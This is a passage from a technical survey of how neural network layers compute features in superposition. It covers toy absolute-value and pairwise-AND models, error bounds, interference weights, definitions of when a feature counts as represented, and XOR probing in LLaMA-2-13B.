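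Whether these weights reduce the expected squared error depends on the feature density p. If magnitudes are uniform between 0 and 1, leaving out the positive side of x₃ adds p/6 to the error, while the two false readings of 1/4 add p/48, an eighth as much. Errors from features being active at the same time add about 1.5p² if dedicated neurons handle the other side of each feature, so these weights stop reducing the error at a density of about 0.1. The first slightly polysemantic neurons in the 100-feature run also appear at 0.1, but that is probably a coincidence, since those features differ in importance and training would choose better weights than these.

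Elhage and colleagues do not fully explain a few of the traced network's weights, which they believe act as small conditional biases.

### What the experiment does not show

Elhage and colleagues plot the weights of the 100-feature run but don't measure how much superposition helps. They explain in a footnote that the loss doesn't measure this directly, because making features rarer to get more superposition also changes the task. At density p, a network that always outputs zero has an expected squared error of p/3 per feature, which falls from 0.33 at a density of 1 to 0.00033 at a density of 0.001. The fair comparison is with the naive solution at the same density. Its loss from the 80 features it ignores is at most 1.2% of the total importance times p/3 − p²/4, the same loss per dropped feature as in the storage model.

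It is also unclear how many of the 100 absolute values the network computes, because Elhage and colleagues did not measure accuracy for each feature. They judged the neurons' polysemanticity by eye, and a neuron with many weights may be computing several functions well or a lot of them badly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random initial weights attach several features to the same neuron, and regularization or noise then keeps them there, even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. That mechanism is unlikely to be the main one here, because the features outnumber the neurons and the same architecture gives single-feature neurons on dense inputs. Still, polysemantic weights alone are not enough to determine whether the layer computes more than 40 functions.

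A larger gap lies between the experiment's design and Elhage and colleagues' conclusion that a network can compute with data "represented in superposition". The network's input and output are each a list of 100 separate numbers, one per feature, so neither is in superposition. They chose this design deliberately, treating the input and output layers as layers of an imagined large network without superposition, and the 40 neurons as the smaller network that one would actually observe.

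The claim holds in one sense, because the weights combine 100 features into 40 sums before the ReLU acts, so each neuron applies its nonlinearity to a mixture. But training determines each mixture, and a neuron that should respond only to x₁ and x₂ can have its other 98 weights set to exactly zero, so that no other feature disturbs it. If the input were itself a packed layer, say 100 features in 40 dimensions, the ReLU would also act on interference from other active features. The absolute-value run does not test this case, which would arise in a middle layer of a deep network if its features were in superposition. The run supports the narrower claim that a few neurons can approximate functions of more features than the naive solution allows when the features are rare and arrive separately.

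The output layer helps too. It has one ReLU per feature, so only 40 of the network's 140 ReLUs are in the layer under study. The asymmetric pattern depends completely on the output ReLUs. In the three-feature example, when x₃ = 1, the second output receives a sum of −16, which would give a squared error of 256 if it weren't clipped. The output ReLUs can also do part of the computation. If the hidden layer passed x_i on in its own dimension, the output ReLU would return ReLU(x_i), which equals the absolute value when x_i is positive. Only the negative side would then need a hidden ReLU. The next section covers how much the squared error changes when the readout is purely linear.

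A real network might be able to do the same clean-up with the ReLUs of its next layer. But cleaning up every feature this way takes one neuron per feature, and a layer that wide would not need superposition.

### Other functions

None of the outside researchers who listed the paper's experiments they had repeated included the absolute-value runs. In his list, Nanda proposed replicating them and then trying other targets: x², the AND and OR of pairs of yes/no inputs, and the maximum of two numbers. He also asked whether the asymmetric pattern occurs in small language models.

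Thaman, Rigg and colleagues (2023) took up several of these suggestions at a research hackathon and reported the results in *Experiments in Superposition*. They trained networks on |x|, AND, OR, x² and max(|x|, |y|), once with ReLUs and once with GELUs, which are smoother than ReLUs and used in many language models. The report, which has not been peer reviewed, consists mostly of weight plots with brief remarks. For x², the GELU networks learned more extreme weights than the ReLU networks. For max(|x|, |y|), the networks learned a much simpler representation than for the other functions, and the ReLU version did worse than the GELU version, which surprised the group. They suspected the networks had too few neurons.

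That guess is reasonable. Since

max(|x|, |y|) = ½|x + y| + ½|x − y|,

one layer can compute the function exactly, but it takes four ReLU neurons for each pair of inputs, against two for a single absolute value. (Nanda had listed it as an example of a function that would need several layers. By this identity, one is enough.) The remarks extend the 2022 result to more functions only in the loose sense that the same kind of network trains on them. As with the original, nobody compared the trained networks with the naive solution.

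Thaman and colleagues also trained the storage autoencoder on 32 features with hidden layers of 20 to 120 units, and found polysemantic units at every size, including sizes with far more units than features. This is weak evidence that polysemanticity can arise without a shortage of neurons, because the autoencoder has a linear hidden layer and applies a ReLU only to the output. As with word embeddings, the coordinates of such a layer are not special, so nothing makes its units line up with features, however many units there are.

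### From absolute values to ANDs

The absolute value is a weak test of how much a layer can compute. The task has one output per input, so a network with 100 input features has to compute at most 100 new ones. Two neurons can compute each absolute value exactly, which limits the possible saving to 200 neurons. Because each output depends on a single input, the task never requires the network to combine features, which one would expect to be most of what a layer in a larger network does.

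The universal AND task (U-AND) differs on each of these points. It asks for the AND of every pair among m yes/no features. The naive solution uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x + y − 1), which comes to 4,950 neurons for 100 features, so a layer that solved the task with a few hundred would use far fewer. The target values are 0 and 1, so one can check whether every output is within some ε of the correct value. Mean squared error is a weaker test, because a network that always outputs 0 scores well when ANDs are rarely true. Nanda's list suggested a similar task, in which a network has one output for the maximum of every pair of inputs. For yes/no inputs the maximum is the OR, and x OR y equals x + y minus the AND, so a network that solves either problem has nearly solved the other.

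Hänni and colleagues work with yes/no features and pairwise gates. Their input layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, a case the absolute-value model leaves out.

In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a small network trained on the new task learned to compute the ANDs with a dense solution, in which every neuron helps to compute every output. In the known mathematical construction, by contrast, each neuron connects to only some of the inputs. The solution also differs from those of the 2022 networks, in which a neuron has one main feature and a few faint ones. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* notes that worked examples of any kind remain scarce, and builds its own from the AND-like task of recognizing which first names go with which last names.

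## Why computing costs more than storing

A layer can store several times more sparse features than it has dimensions. Computing more new features than it has neurons should be harder, for three reasons. First, each neuron supplies only one nonlinear function, and a layer has few neurons. Second, each neuron applies its function to a sum that may already contain interference. Third, later layers take the results as inputs, so an error in one layer can grow in the next. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) treats having too few nonlinearities and having inputs already in superposition as separate difficulties, and they need separate arguments.

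### Few neurons and a linear read-off

Linear operations on packed features can be almost free. If two features share one dimension as an antipodal pair and a later layer needs both values doubled, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give this example in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Nonlinear functions are harder to share, and the simplest case to work out is a layer that must compute the ReLU of each of its inputs:

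h = ReLU(Ax)

y′ = Bh, with target y_i = ReLU(x_i).

There are F features but only N neurons, the neurons have no bias, and the read-off B is linear. Suppose that exactly one feature is active at a time, with a value drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. We can then derive a lower bound on the squared error in four steps.

1. If feature j has a positive value x, neuron n outputs x · ReLU(A_nj). Output i is therefore x · M_ij, where M = B · ReLU(A) and the ReLU acts on each entry of A.
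2. The correct output is x for i = j and 0 otherwise, so M should be the identity matrix I. Over all F choices of the active feature, the squared error is x² times the sum of the squared entries of M − I.
3. Each row of M is a weighted sum of the N rows of ReLU(A). Row i should be the i-th unit vector, and the closest it can get is that vector's projection onto the space that the N rows span. The squared lengths of the F projections add up to the dimension of this space, which is at most N. The squared entries of M − I therefore add up to at least F − N.
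4. The value is positive half the time, and x² then averages 1/3, which gives a factor of 1/6. Negative values can only add to the error.

So the squared error, summed over the outputs and over the F possible active features, is at least (F − N)/6. The naive solution reaches this minimum by computing N of the functions exactly and ignoring the rest, each of which adds 1/6 to the error.

For 100 features and 50 neurons, the minimum loss is 50/6 in total, or 1/12 per feature. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) trained bias-free networks of this size and give the same figure, 0.0833, as the loss of the naive solution. When the targets were exactly the ReLUs of the inputs, their networks did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs.

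The bound is weaker when several features can be active at once. If each is active independently with probability p, the calculation covers only the inputs with a single active feature, so it guarantees only that no network gets below (1 − p)^(F−1) times the naive loss. For 100 features, that is 91% of the naive loss at p = 0.001 but only 37% at p = 0.01. Bhagat and colleagues found networks that beat the naive loss at densities above about 0.2. Those networks give half the features a neuron each. For the other half, they use the combined activity of all the features to approximate a constant offset, which gives a lower loss than outputting zero.

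This proof barely depends on the hidden ReLUs. The outputs are a linear read-off from a layer of width N, so for any fixed x, the outputs for the F possible active features form a matrix of rank at most N, whatever the hidden neurons compute. Adding biases to the neurons, changing the activation function or adding layers before this one therefore doesn't change the bound, and adding a constant to each output lowers it by at most 1/6. The same rank limit kept the linear storage models from gaining anything from superposition.

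The storage autoencoder did better because it had a ReLU on every output, and adding output ReLUs avoids the bound here too. Three hidden neurons are then enough to compute any number of these functions exactly, as long as only one feature is active at a time. Each feature gets three positive input weights that add up to 1, chosen so that the features' weight triples lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others, so each feature has a read-off that is positive for its own triple and negative or zero for the rest. The output ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

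This construction has two problems. For 100 features, its read-off weights exceed 1,000, so they magnify any error in a hidden value more than a thousandfold. More importantly, the network now has 100 output ReLUs, which could have computed the 100 targets without any hidden layer. A fair test of whether N nonlinearities can compute F targets must not let the read-off add F more nonlinearities, and under that rule the bound applies.

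### Squared error and fourth-power error

The bound also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose two features share one neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and both outputs read it with weight 1/2. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the outputs are 1/2 and 1/2 instead of 1 and 0. When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, they are 1/2 and 1/2 instead of 0 and 1. That makes four errors of 1/2. If the neuron instead computes one feature and ignores the other, three outputs are correct and one is wrong by 1.

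Sharing and ignoring a feature give the same total squared error, since 4 × (1/2)² = 1. Under fourth-power error, sharing gives 4 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/4 of the error from ignoring a feature. If values are uniform between −1 and 1, both totals shrink by the same factor for a given exponent, so their ratio is unchanged. For a general exponent q, sharing gives 2^(2−q) times the error of ignoring a feature, so the two are equal only at q = 2.

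Linda Linsefors and a co-author, Phil, found the same tie for stored yes/no features in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which advises against squared error for toy models of superposition. Linda had been training networks to run more small circuits than they had neurons, with noise in the inputs to imitate a middle layer. The networks gave each circuit as few neurons as they could, and the post tries to explain why. For three features in two dimensions with one active at a time, Linda and Phil compare dropping a feature, merging two features and placing all three at 120°. The squared errors are equal. The fourth-power errors, which follow from the same readings, are not:

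| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| One feature dropped | 1 | 1 |
| Two features merged, one separate | 1 | 1/4 |
| Three directions at 120° | 1 | 1/9 |

(Each figure adds up the errors over the three cases in which one feature is on. The last row applies only to storage, because two ReLU neurons without biases cannot produce the 120° arrangement: their outputs are never negative.)

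When Linda and Phil trained small linear autoencoders with one active feature, squared error gave a different arrangement from run to run, sometimes with two nearly identical directions, while fourth-power error gave a clear pattern. They suspected, but did not prove, that under squared error every arrangement that uses all the dimensions has the same loss with its best read-off. Step 3 above proves this by showing that the best read-off for any N linearly independent rows leaves an error of exactly F − N.

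In the limit of very rare features, then, squared error favors neither sharing neurons nor leaving them unshared. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that training still ends at the naive solution, in which the network computes half the functions and ignores the other half. The bound doesn't explain this result. The cause may be the rare inputs with two active features, or the course of training.

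The survey also notes that squared error produces sharing in the storage models but favours the naive solution in this task. It warns against treating this as a universal difference between representing and computing. The output ReLUs are a likely cause of the contrast, since the storage autoencoder has one per feature and this task has none.

The right error measure depends on how the next layer uses the outputs. Fifty neurons can serve 100 features evenly, so that the active feature reads 1/2 instead of 1 and the other 99 readings are off by about 0.05. This layer has the same total squared error as the naive solution, which ignores half the features, but about an eighth of the fourth-power error. Doubling every reading makes the active feature exactly right and the others wrong by about 0.1, so a threshold at 1/2 can pick out the active feature. The squared error is then twice that of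 the naive solution, even though the doubled readings are better for a next layer that only has to tell "on" from "off".

Changing the error measure changes how trained networks use their neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found that a network with 50 neurons shares them among all 100 functions when training minimises the fourth power of the error. So the rank bound limits what a network can gain under one error measure, but doesn't rule out useful computation with fewer neurons than functions.

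### Interference inside the neuron

When features are in superposition, a neuron's input contains interference before the ReLU acts. The three directions at 120° show how much this can distort the neuron's output. Let r₁ and r₂ be the dot products of the activation vector with the first two directions. The AND neuron for separate inputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), becomes ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1).

| Features on | x₁ + x₂ | r₁ + r₂ | ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1) | ReLU(2(r₁ + r₂) − 1) | Correct AND |
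|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the two features subtracts 1/2 from the other's reading, so the sum is 1 instead of 2 when both are on, and 1/2 instead of 1 when only one is. A neuron with a bias of −1 therefore never fires. Moving the threshold to 1/2 and doubling the result, as in the fifth column, makes the neuron correct on every input except the last. No neuron can get that input right, because it leaves the layer in the same state as when nothing is on.

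The repair works because the interference here always lowers the sum by the same known amount for the inputs that matter. In a layer with many features, the interference varies with which other features are active, and a ReLU turns these varying errors into a systematic one. When only one of an AND neuron's two features is on, the sum sits exactly at the threshold. If the interference is −0.1 or +0.1 with equal probability, the output is 0 or 0.1, so it averages 0.05 when it should be 0. A linear reading of a stored feature would have the same errors of −0.1 and +0.1, but they would average to zero.

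Averaging over many neurons can't remove a systematic error, but a read-off can cancel it by subtracting some neurons from others that have the same error. In the trained network that Newgas analysed, the read-off for a pair adds the neurons that treat the two inputs alike and subtracts those that treat them differently. Newgas models the effect of all other inputs as noise in each neuron's sum and estimates that averaging over d neurons with s features on leaves an output variance of order s²/d. The inputs in that experiment are separate, so all the noise comes from neurons being used for many pairs.

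The three-vector example may overstate the problem, because its layer is as cramped as a layer can be. With 10 active features in 10,000 dimensions, a typical reading is off by only about 0.03. A neuron that adds two such readings is off by about 0.045, so a bias of −1 works nearly as well as on separate inputs.

That answers the worry for a neuron that computes one AND. But a layer has too few neurons to use one per AND, so neurons must be shared, and a shared neuron has to add up many readings. In the U-AND construction of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron sums a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, and the read-off for a pair averages the neurons whose subsets contain both features. With separate inputs, the features in the subset that are off contribute exactly zero, but with packed inputs each contributes some interference, which is small because the dimension is high.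 If the subset has 400 features and each reading has an error of 0.03 with a random sign, the sum is off by about √400 × 0.03, or 0.6, which is enough to switch the neuron on or off by mistake.

In the theorems, the extra width that computing requires depends on the inputs and the construction. For separate inputs, Hänni and colleagues need a width that grows only as a power of log m. For packed inputs, their theorem gives a width of about √m, while the paper's abstract gives m^(2/3). Another result in the paper uses dense random weights and covers packed inputs even when m is any fixed power of the width. At least part of the extra width for packed inputs therefore comes from the sparse construction rather than from packing itself.

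### Errors that pass through layers

The storage models decode each feature once, at the end. If several later layers in a larger network read the same stored feature, each starts from the same activation vector, so an error in one reading doesn't make the others worse. But when a computed feature becomes an input to the next computation, its error is carried into that computation too.

Errors can double with each layer of ANDs. Suppose every reading is within ε of the correct 0 or 1, and one neuron computes each AND as ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1). The errors in the two readings can add, so the result is within 2ε of the correct value. ANDs of these results are within 4ε, and after L layers the bound is 2^L · ε. Starting from ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 0.32 after five layers and 0.64 after six, when "on" and "off" can no longer be reliably told apart. Errors with independent random signs grow by a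 factor of about √2 per layer and would take about twelve layers to reach 0.64. These figures leave out the new interference that each layer adds when it stores its outputs in superposition.

The number of active features can grow too. If 10 features are on, 45 of their pairwise ANDs are true, and taking pairwise ANDs of those gives 990 true ANDs. In 10,000 dimensions, the typical interference rises from 0.03 to 0.07 and then to 0.31. Hänni and colleagues avoid this by assuming that at most s features are on at every layer of the circuit. A network could satisfy this assumption by computing only the ANDs it needs, but not by computing the AND of every pair.

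Networks can, however, clean up errors between steps. A yes/no feature should be 0 or 1, so a layer can round its reading r. For example, ReLU(2r − 1/2) − ReLU(2r − 3/2) returns exactly 0 for any r within 1/4 of 0 and exactly 1 for any r within 1/4 of 1. This takes two neurons per feature, which is too many for a layer with more features than neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer of width d can instead share neurons across features and re-encode all m features with less interference, as long as m is at most about d^1.5 and the incoming interference is at most about 1/√d. Alternating such layers with layers that compute doubles the depth, but lets a network run deep circuits on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Features with continuous values are harder to clean up because they have no fixed value to round to. It is uncertain whether trained networks do anything similar.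 In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, small changes to an activation vector barely affect the output, which Hänni and colleagues count as weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments that point to feature-specific error correction in large language models.

### Interference in the weights

Interference between layers leaves its mark on the weights as well. In terms of the original features, the sum r₁ + r₂ in the three-vector example equals x₁/2 + x₂/2 − x₃. The repaired neuron is therefore

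ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 1).

This is the textbook AND neuron with an extra weight of −2 from feature 3. The AND of features 1 and 2 does not depend on feature 3, and removing the weight would make the neuron correct on all eight inputs. The weight is there only because three feature directions have to share a plane.

Olah and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight. They argue that if two layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition too. Someone who had found every feature correctly would still see connections that serve no purpose, like the −2 above. The note considers two definitions. The first defines the interference weight as the difference between the observed weight and the ideal one. The second counts any weight that can be removed without making the loss worse. The −2 is an interference weight under both definitions.

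Olah and colleagues also reinterpret the 2022 storage autoencoder. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so WᵀW is a table of weights from each input feature to each output feature, and the ideal table is the identity. On this view, storing features means running the simplest circuit in superposition, one that copies its input. They then replace the identity with another matrix A and train a network to approximate y = ReLU(Ax + v) for 128 features through 16 dimensions. The feature-to-feature table in that network has rank at most 16, so it can't match most choices of A exactly, and the network has to rely on the output ReLUs to filter out the error.

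In the copying model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, two networks trained from different random starts agree on the real weights, which are clearly positive in both, but their interference weights are unrelated. In the model with a general A, real and interference weights overlap in size, so a size cutoff can't separate them. Olah and colleagues call the note very preliminary and ask readers to hold all its claims with low confidence.

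A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), found such weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This does little harm, because other parts of the network outweigh it in the contexts where "IN" appears. The network's 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Helpful and harmful connections occur at every size, so picking out the largest weights is not a reliable way to find the circuits. Even a strict count of the most helpful connections exceeds the number of parameters in the network, though a better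 choice of features might reduce that count.

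## When a feature counts as computed

A layer computes a feature if the layer's output represents the feature and its input does not. The number of computed features therefore depends on the definition of "represents", and can range from none to millions. Hänni and colleagues define three standards for representing yes/no features and base their theorems on one of them.

### Three standards

Write a(x) for a layer's activation vector on input x, f(x) for the correct value of a feature (0 or 1), and r for a read-off, which may include a constant. A feature is linearly separable if some read-off is higher on every input where the feature is on than on any input where it is off:

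r · a(x₁) < r · a(x₂) whenever f(x₁) = 0 and f(x₂) = 1.

The ε-linear standard, already familiar from storage, puts a limit on the error of the read-off on every allowed input:

|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε.

ReLU-linear representation applies to a whole set of m features at once. Let F(x) be the list of their correct values and R a matrix with one read-off per row. The features are ReLU-linearly represented if

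E ‖F(x) − ReLU(R a(x))‖ < ε,

where E is the average over inputs and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Here each reading passes through a ReLU of its own, and only the average error has to be small. This is close to what the 2022 storage autoencoder was trained to achieve, although its loss used squared error.

With the three directions at 120°, if at most one feature is on, each feature is linearly separable, and a ReLU on each dot product recovers all three exactly. Without a ReLU, the smallest possible worst error is 1/6. Taking two thirds of the dot product and adding 1/6 achieves this, giving 5/6 when the feature is on, −1/6 when another is on and 1/6 when none is. No other read-off without a ReLU does better, because the activation with no feature on is the average of the three activations with one feature on, so its reading must be the average of theirs. The features therefore have an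 ε-linear representation only for ε above 1/6.

A network can also have a low average error while failing completely. If 100 features are each independently on with probability 0.001, a network that outputs 0 for all their pairwise ANDs has an average error of about 0.005, summed over all pairs.

### Why separable features may not combine

A feature can be linearly separable even when some inputs with it on are arbitrarily close to inputs with it off. Hänni and colleagues illustrate the problem with points (x₁, x₂) in a square, where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. Feature 1 is on when x₁ > 0 and feature 2 is on when x₂ > 0, so neither has a gap between on and off. Each feature is linearly separable, but their AND is not, because no straight line separates the quadrant where both are on from the rest of the square.

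Their theorem makes a stronger claim, that for some separable features no layer of ReLU neurons makes the AND separable either. The sketched proof uses the square and argues that a separating function would have to be infinitely steep at the boundary. That argument fails for this example, since three neurons can compute the smaller of the two coordinates,

min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

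which is positive exactly when both features are on. A small change rescues the theorem. Let feature 1 also be on at x₁ = 0, while feature 2 stays off at x₂ = 0. Then the AND is on at P = (0, 1/2) and off at Q = (1/2, 0). But P is a limit of points where the AND is off, and Q is a limit of points where it is on. Any continuous function that is lower on all the "off" points than on all the "on" points can be no higher at P than at Q, although P is "on" and Q is "off". A ReLU layer is continuous, so it can't separate them.

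The weaker conclusion matters more in practice. On the original square, no layer can give the AND an ε-linear representation with ε below 1/2, because its output would have to jump by a fixed amount between nearly identical points. If the weights are of moderate size, a small difference in the input stays small in the output.

Features with ε-linear representations do combine, provided ε is below 1/4. Let t be the sum of the readings of two such features. It is within 2ε of the number of features that are on, which is 0, 1 or 2. For ε = 0.1, two neurons give

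(ReLU(t − 1.2) − ReLU(t − 1.8)) / 0.6,

which is exactly 0 if t is at most 1.2 and exactly 1 if t is at least 1.8. That is the AND, and replacing the two thresholds with 0.2 and 0.8 gives the OR. Hänni and colleagues prove only that a two-neuron layer represents the AND and OR with some error ε′, which they don't bound, and leave a version with no growth in error as an exercise. These neurons serve a single AND, so this shows that ε-linear features are usable and says nothing about saving neurons.

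### The universal AND task

The U-AND task is to compute the AND of every pair among m yes/no features. Feature k has value b_k, and at most s features are on in any allowed input. Under the ε-linear standard, each AND must have a linear read-off from the layer's neurons that is within ε of the correct value on every allowed input.

In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron sums a random subset of the inputs with a bias of −1, and the read-off for a pair of features averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Let p be the probability that an input belongs to a neuron's subset. A neuron with n active inputs outputs max(0, n − 1), which is zero unless at least two are on. With s features on in total, there are three cases.

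| Features k and ℓ | Output of a neuron connected to both | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 plus the number of other active inputs it has | p(s − 2) |
| One on | The number of other active inputs it has | p(s − 1) |
| Neither on | Above 0 only if it has two or more other active inputs | about p²s²/2 |

The errors are never negative, and a small p keeps them small. But each pair shares about p²d of the d neurons, so if p is too small, some pairs will share none.

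For example, suppose there are 10,000 input features and 10,000 neurons, each feature connects to each neuron with probability p = 0.05, and three features are on. A pair of features shares 25 neurons on average. The average error is 0.05 for a pair with both features on, 0.1 for a pair with one on, and 0.007 for a pair with neither on. The naive solution, which uses one neuron per pair, would need about 50 million neurons.

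These averages don't satisfy the ε-linear standard, which applies to every input and every pair. Among 50 million pairs, about a dozen will share four neurons or fewer by chance. If a pair shares four, some third input probably connects to three of them. When that input and one member of the pair are on, the reading is 3/4 instead of 0.

To rule out such accidents, Hänni and colleagues set p = log² m/√d, so that each pair shares about log⁴ m neurons. For separate inputs, they choose a width d of order log⁸ m/ε². Squaring the number of inputs m roughly squares the number of ANDs but only doubles log m, so the width grows by a factor of 2⁸ = 256.

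The prescription breaks down at small sizes. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, log² m/√d is about 2.1, which can't be a probability. For 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.1, the formula (with its unstated constant set to 1) gives a width of about 500 million neurons, a thousand times that of the naive solution. The construction needs fewer neurons than the naive solution only once there are around 400,000 inputs. A more careful choice of p would improve on this, but a polylogarithmic width can still be very large at the sizes of real layers.

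*Computation in Superposition*, a condensed account of the same mathematics, checks the construction using numbers like those of a small language model: 500 neurons and 4,000 features, with 10 to 20 features active. The errors stay small only if p is below about 0.05 to 0.1. But the chance that a given pair of features shares no neuron is about e^(−p²d), so p has to be above 0.18 for all 8 million pairs to share one, and no value of p meets both conditions. At p = 0.03, only 36% of the pairs share a neuron.

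Even 36% overestimates how many ANDs one could read. Most of those pairs share exactly one neuron, so the AND must be read from that neuron alone. When 15 features are on, including exactly one from the pair, there is a 35% chance that another active feature also feeds into the neuron, so that its value is at least 1 when the AND is 0.

### New features as directions

A layer can also represent its new features in the way a storage layer does, as a sum of feature directions. For U-AND this means that

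h ≈ Σ (b_k AND b_ℓ) φ_kℓ,

where h is the list of neuron outputs, the sum runs over all pairs, and the directions φ_kℓ are nearly perpendicular. The construction has this property too. The direction for a pair is 1 on the neurons that the pair shares and 0 elsewhere, and two such directions overlap little because few neurons belong to both.

A feature can be readable from a layer without being a term in the sum that makes up the layer's activation. Suppose a layer has three outputs, f₁, f₂ and f₁ AND f₂. The OR of the two features is f₁ + f₂ minus the AND, and their XOR (on when exactly one of them is on) is f₁ + f₂ minus twice the AND. Five features can then be read from three dimensions without error, on dense inputs as well as sparse ones. The layer is not in superposition in any useful sense, because two of the five are weighted sums of the others. The sum is also not unique, since the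 same three numbers can be written as a combination of three directions or of four. Anyone counting new features has to decide whether the OR and the XOR count as new once the AND is there.

The U-AND layer also contains ANDs that it was not built for. *Computation in Superposition* shows how to get the AND of three features from this pairwise layer by adding the averages for the three pairs, each taken over neurons connected to both features, and subtracting the average over neurons connected to all three. If all three features are on, the pair averages are each about 1 and the triple average is 2, so the result is about 3 − 2 = 1. If only two are on, the pair averages sum to about 1 and the triple average is 1, so the result is about 0. This requires enough neurons connected to all three features.

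### ANDs and XORs before the layer

The ANDs may already be readable from a layer's input. For two yes/no features that arrive as separate numbers, the expression

(f₁ + f₂)/2 − 1/4

is −1/4, 1/4 or 3/4 when none, one or both are on, so it gives the AND with error 1/4 and no nonlinearity. It is also the best that a weighted sum plus a constant can do. Any such sum has the same total over (0,0) and (1,1) as over (0,1) and (1,0), whereas the correct totals for AND differ by 1, so at least one of the four errors is 1/4 or more. For XOR the correct totals differ by 2, so the worst error is at least 1/2, which a constant reading of 1/2 already achieves.

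| Standard | Input represents AND? | Input represents XOR? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear separability | Yes | No |
| ε-linear, ε above 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| ε-linear, ε above 1/4 and up to 1/2 | Yes | No |
| ε-linear, ε of 1/4 or less | No | No |
| ReLU-linear | Yes, exactly | Yes, if the two are rarely on together |

Only the row with ε of 1/4 or less requires a layer that computes ANDs. An error of 1/4 also makes the readings too inaccurate for further computation. Suppose a later layer needs to count how many of f₁ ∧ f₂ and f₃ ∧ f₄ are true. Adding the two approximate readings gives (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ − 1)/2, which is 1/2 whenever exactly two of the four features are on. The sum is therefore the same when f₁ and f₂ are on, where the correct count is 1, as when f₁ and f₃ are on, where it is 0.

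Under the ReLU-linear standard, the AND is present in the input because the read-off computes it, as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). This can be defended on the grounds that a neuron in the next layer could do the same, but that argument sets no obvious limit on how complex the read-off can be. A read-off as large as a whole language model could recover everything the model works out from the input text alone, and the model's own layers would then count as computing nothing. Restricting the read-off to a weighted sum allows only the first operation that a neuron in the next layer performs. That is a reasonable convention for neurons, but a different one may be natural for attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text. Hänni and colleagues say that later findings could call for revising their choice.

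### A layer with random weights

Hänni and colleagues prove that an untrained ReLU layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases almost certainly ε-linearly represents every pairwise AND. A width of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is enough.

The read-off for features k and ℓ adds the outputs of neurons in which their weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others, as in the trained network that Newgas analysed. If either feature is off, its weight has no effect on a neuron's output, so the output is as likely to be added as subtracted, and over many neurons the contributions cancel. If both are on, two weights of the same sign add up to a large positive or negative number, and the ReLU keeps the positive ones. Two weights of opposite sign partly cancel. When no other feature is on and the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the average output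 is about 0.80 for same-sign neurons and 0.33 for the others. The read-off is therefore positive when both features are on, and dividing it by the right constant makes it 1.

That constant depends on how many features are on. If it is chosen to give a reading of 1 when only the two features are on, the average reading falls to about 0.72 with one more feature on and 0.52 with three more, however wide the layer is. The full proof avoids this problem by assuming that all activation vectors have nearly the same length. Hänni and colleagues remove that assumption by adding two layers that equalise the lengths first. The claim that one random layer is enough therefore applies to inputs that all have about the same number of active features.

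With that restriction, the random layer still counts as computing all the ANDs by the ε-linear standard, because its output represents them to within 1/4 and its input doesn't. Yet nothing selected these ANDs, and nothing later in the network has to depend on them. One can accept that any wide enough nonlinear layer computes a huge number of functions, which makes "computed" a weak property, or also require that some later part of the network uses the feature. I would keep computing a feature separate from using it, since a theorem about a single layer can establish only that a feature is readable, while interpretability researchers usually want to know which features a model uses.

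### Readable or used

In early 2024 this distinction became the subject of a dispute about a real language model. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that a model that linearly represents two features will often also represent their XOR, even if the XOR has no apparent use. Sam Marks set out to refute this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) but ended up agreeing.

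Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B 3,000 statements about where cities are, half of them negated. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and recorded a middle layer's activation vector at the final full stop. He then trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers, on the vectors from 80% of the statements and tested them on the others. The probes could classify statements by the XOR of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement contains 'not'", meaning whether exactly one of the two was true, although the model has no obvious use for this information. For every XOR he tried, at least one probe had perfect or near-perfect accuracy.

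Marks used "linearly represents" to mean only that an accurate probe exists, though he would normally also require the model to use the direction. Even this weaker claim puzzled him, because it seemed to imply that probes should generalize worse than they do. Suppose someone trains a probe for feature A on examples where feature B is always off. On those examples A and A XOR B are identical, so if both directions are equally strong, the probe relies equally on each. Once B is on, A XOR B is the opposite of A, so the two contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. Real probes often keep working when the data change in this way. Marks's plots suggest a partial explanation, since the activations varied much more along the directions for the original features than along those for the XORs.

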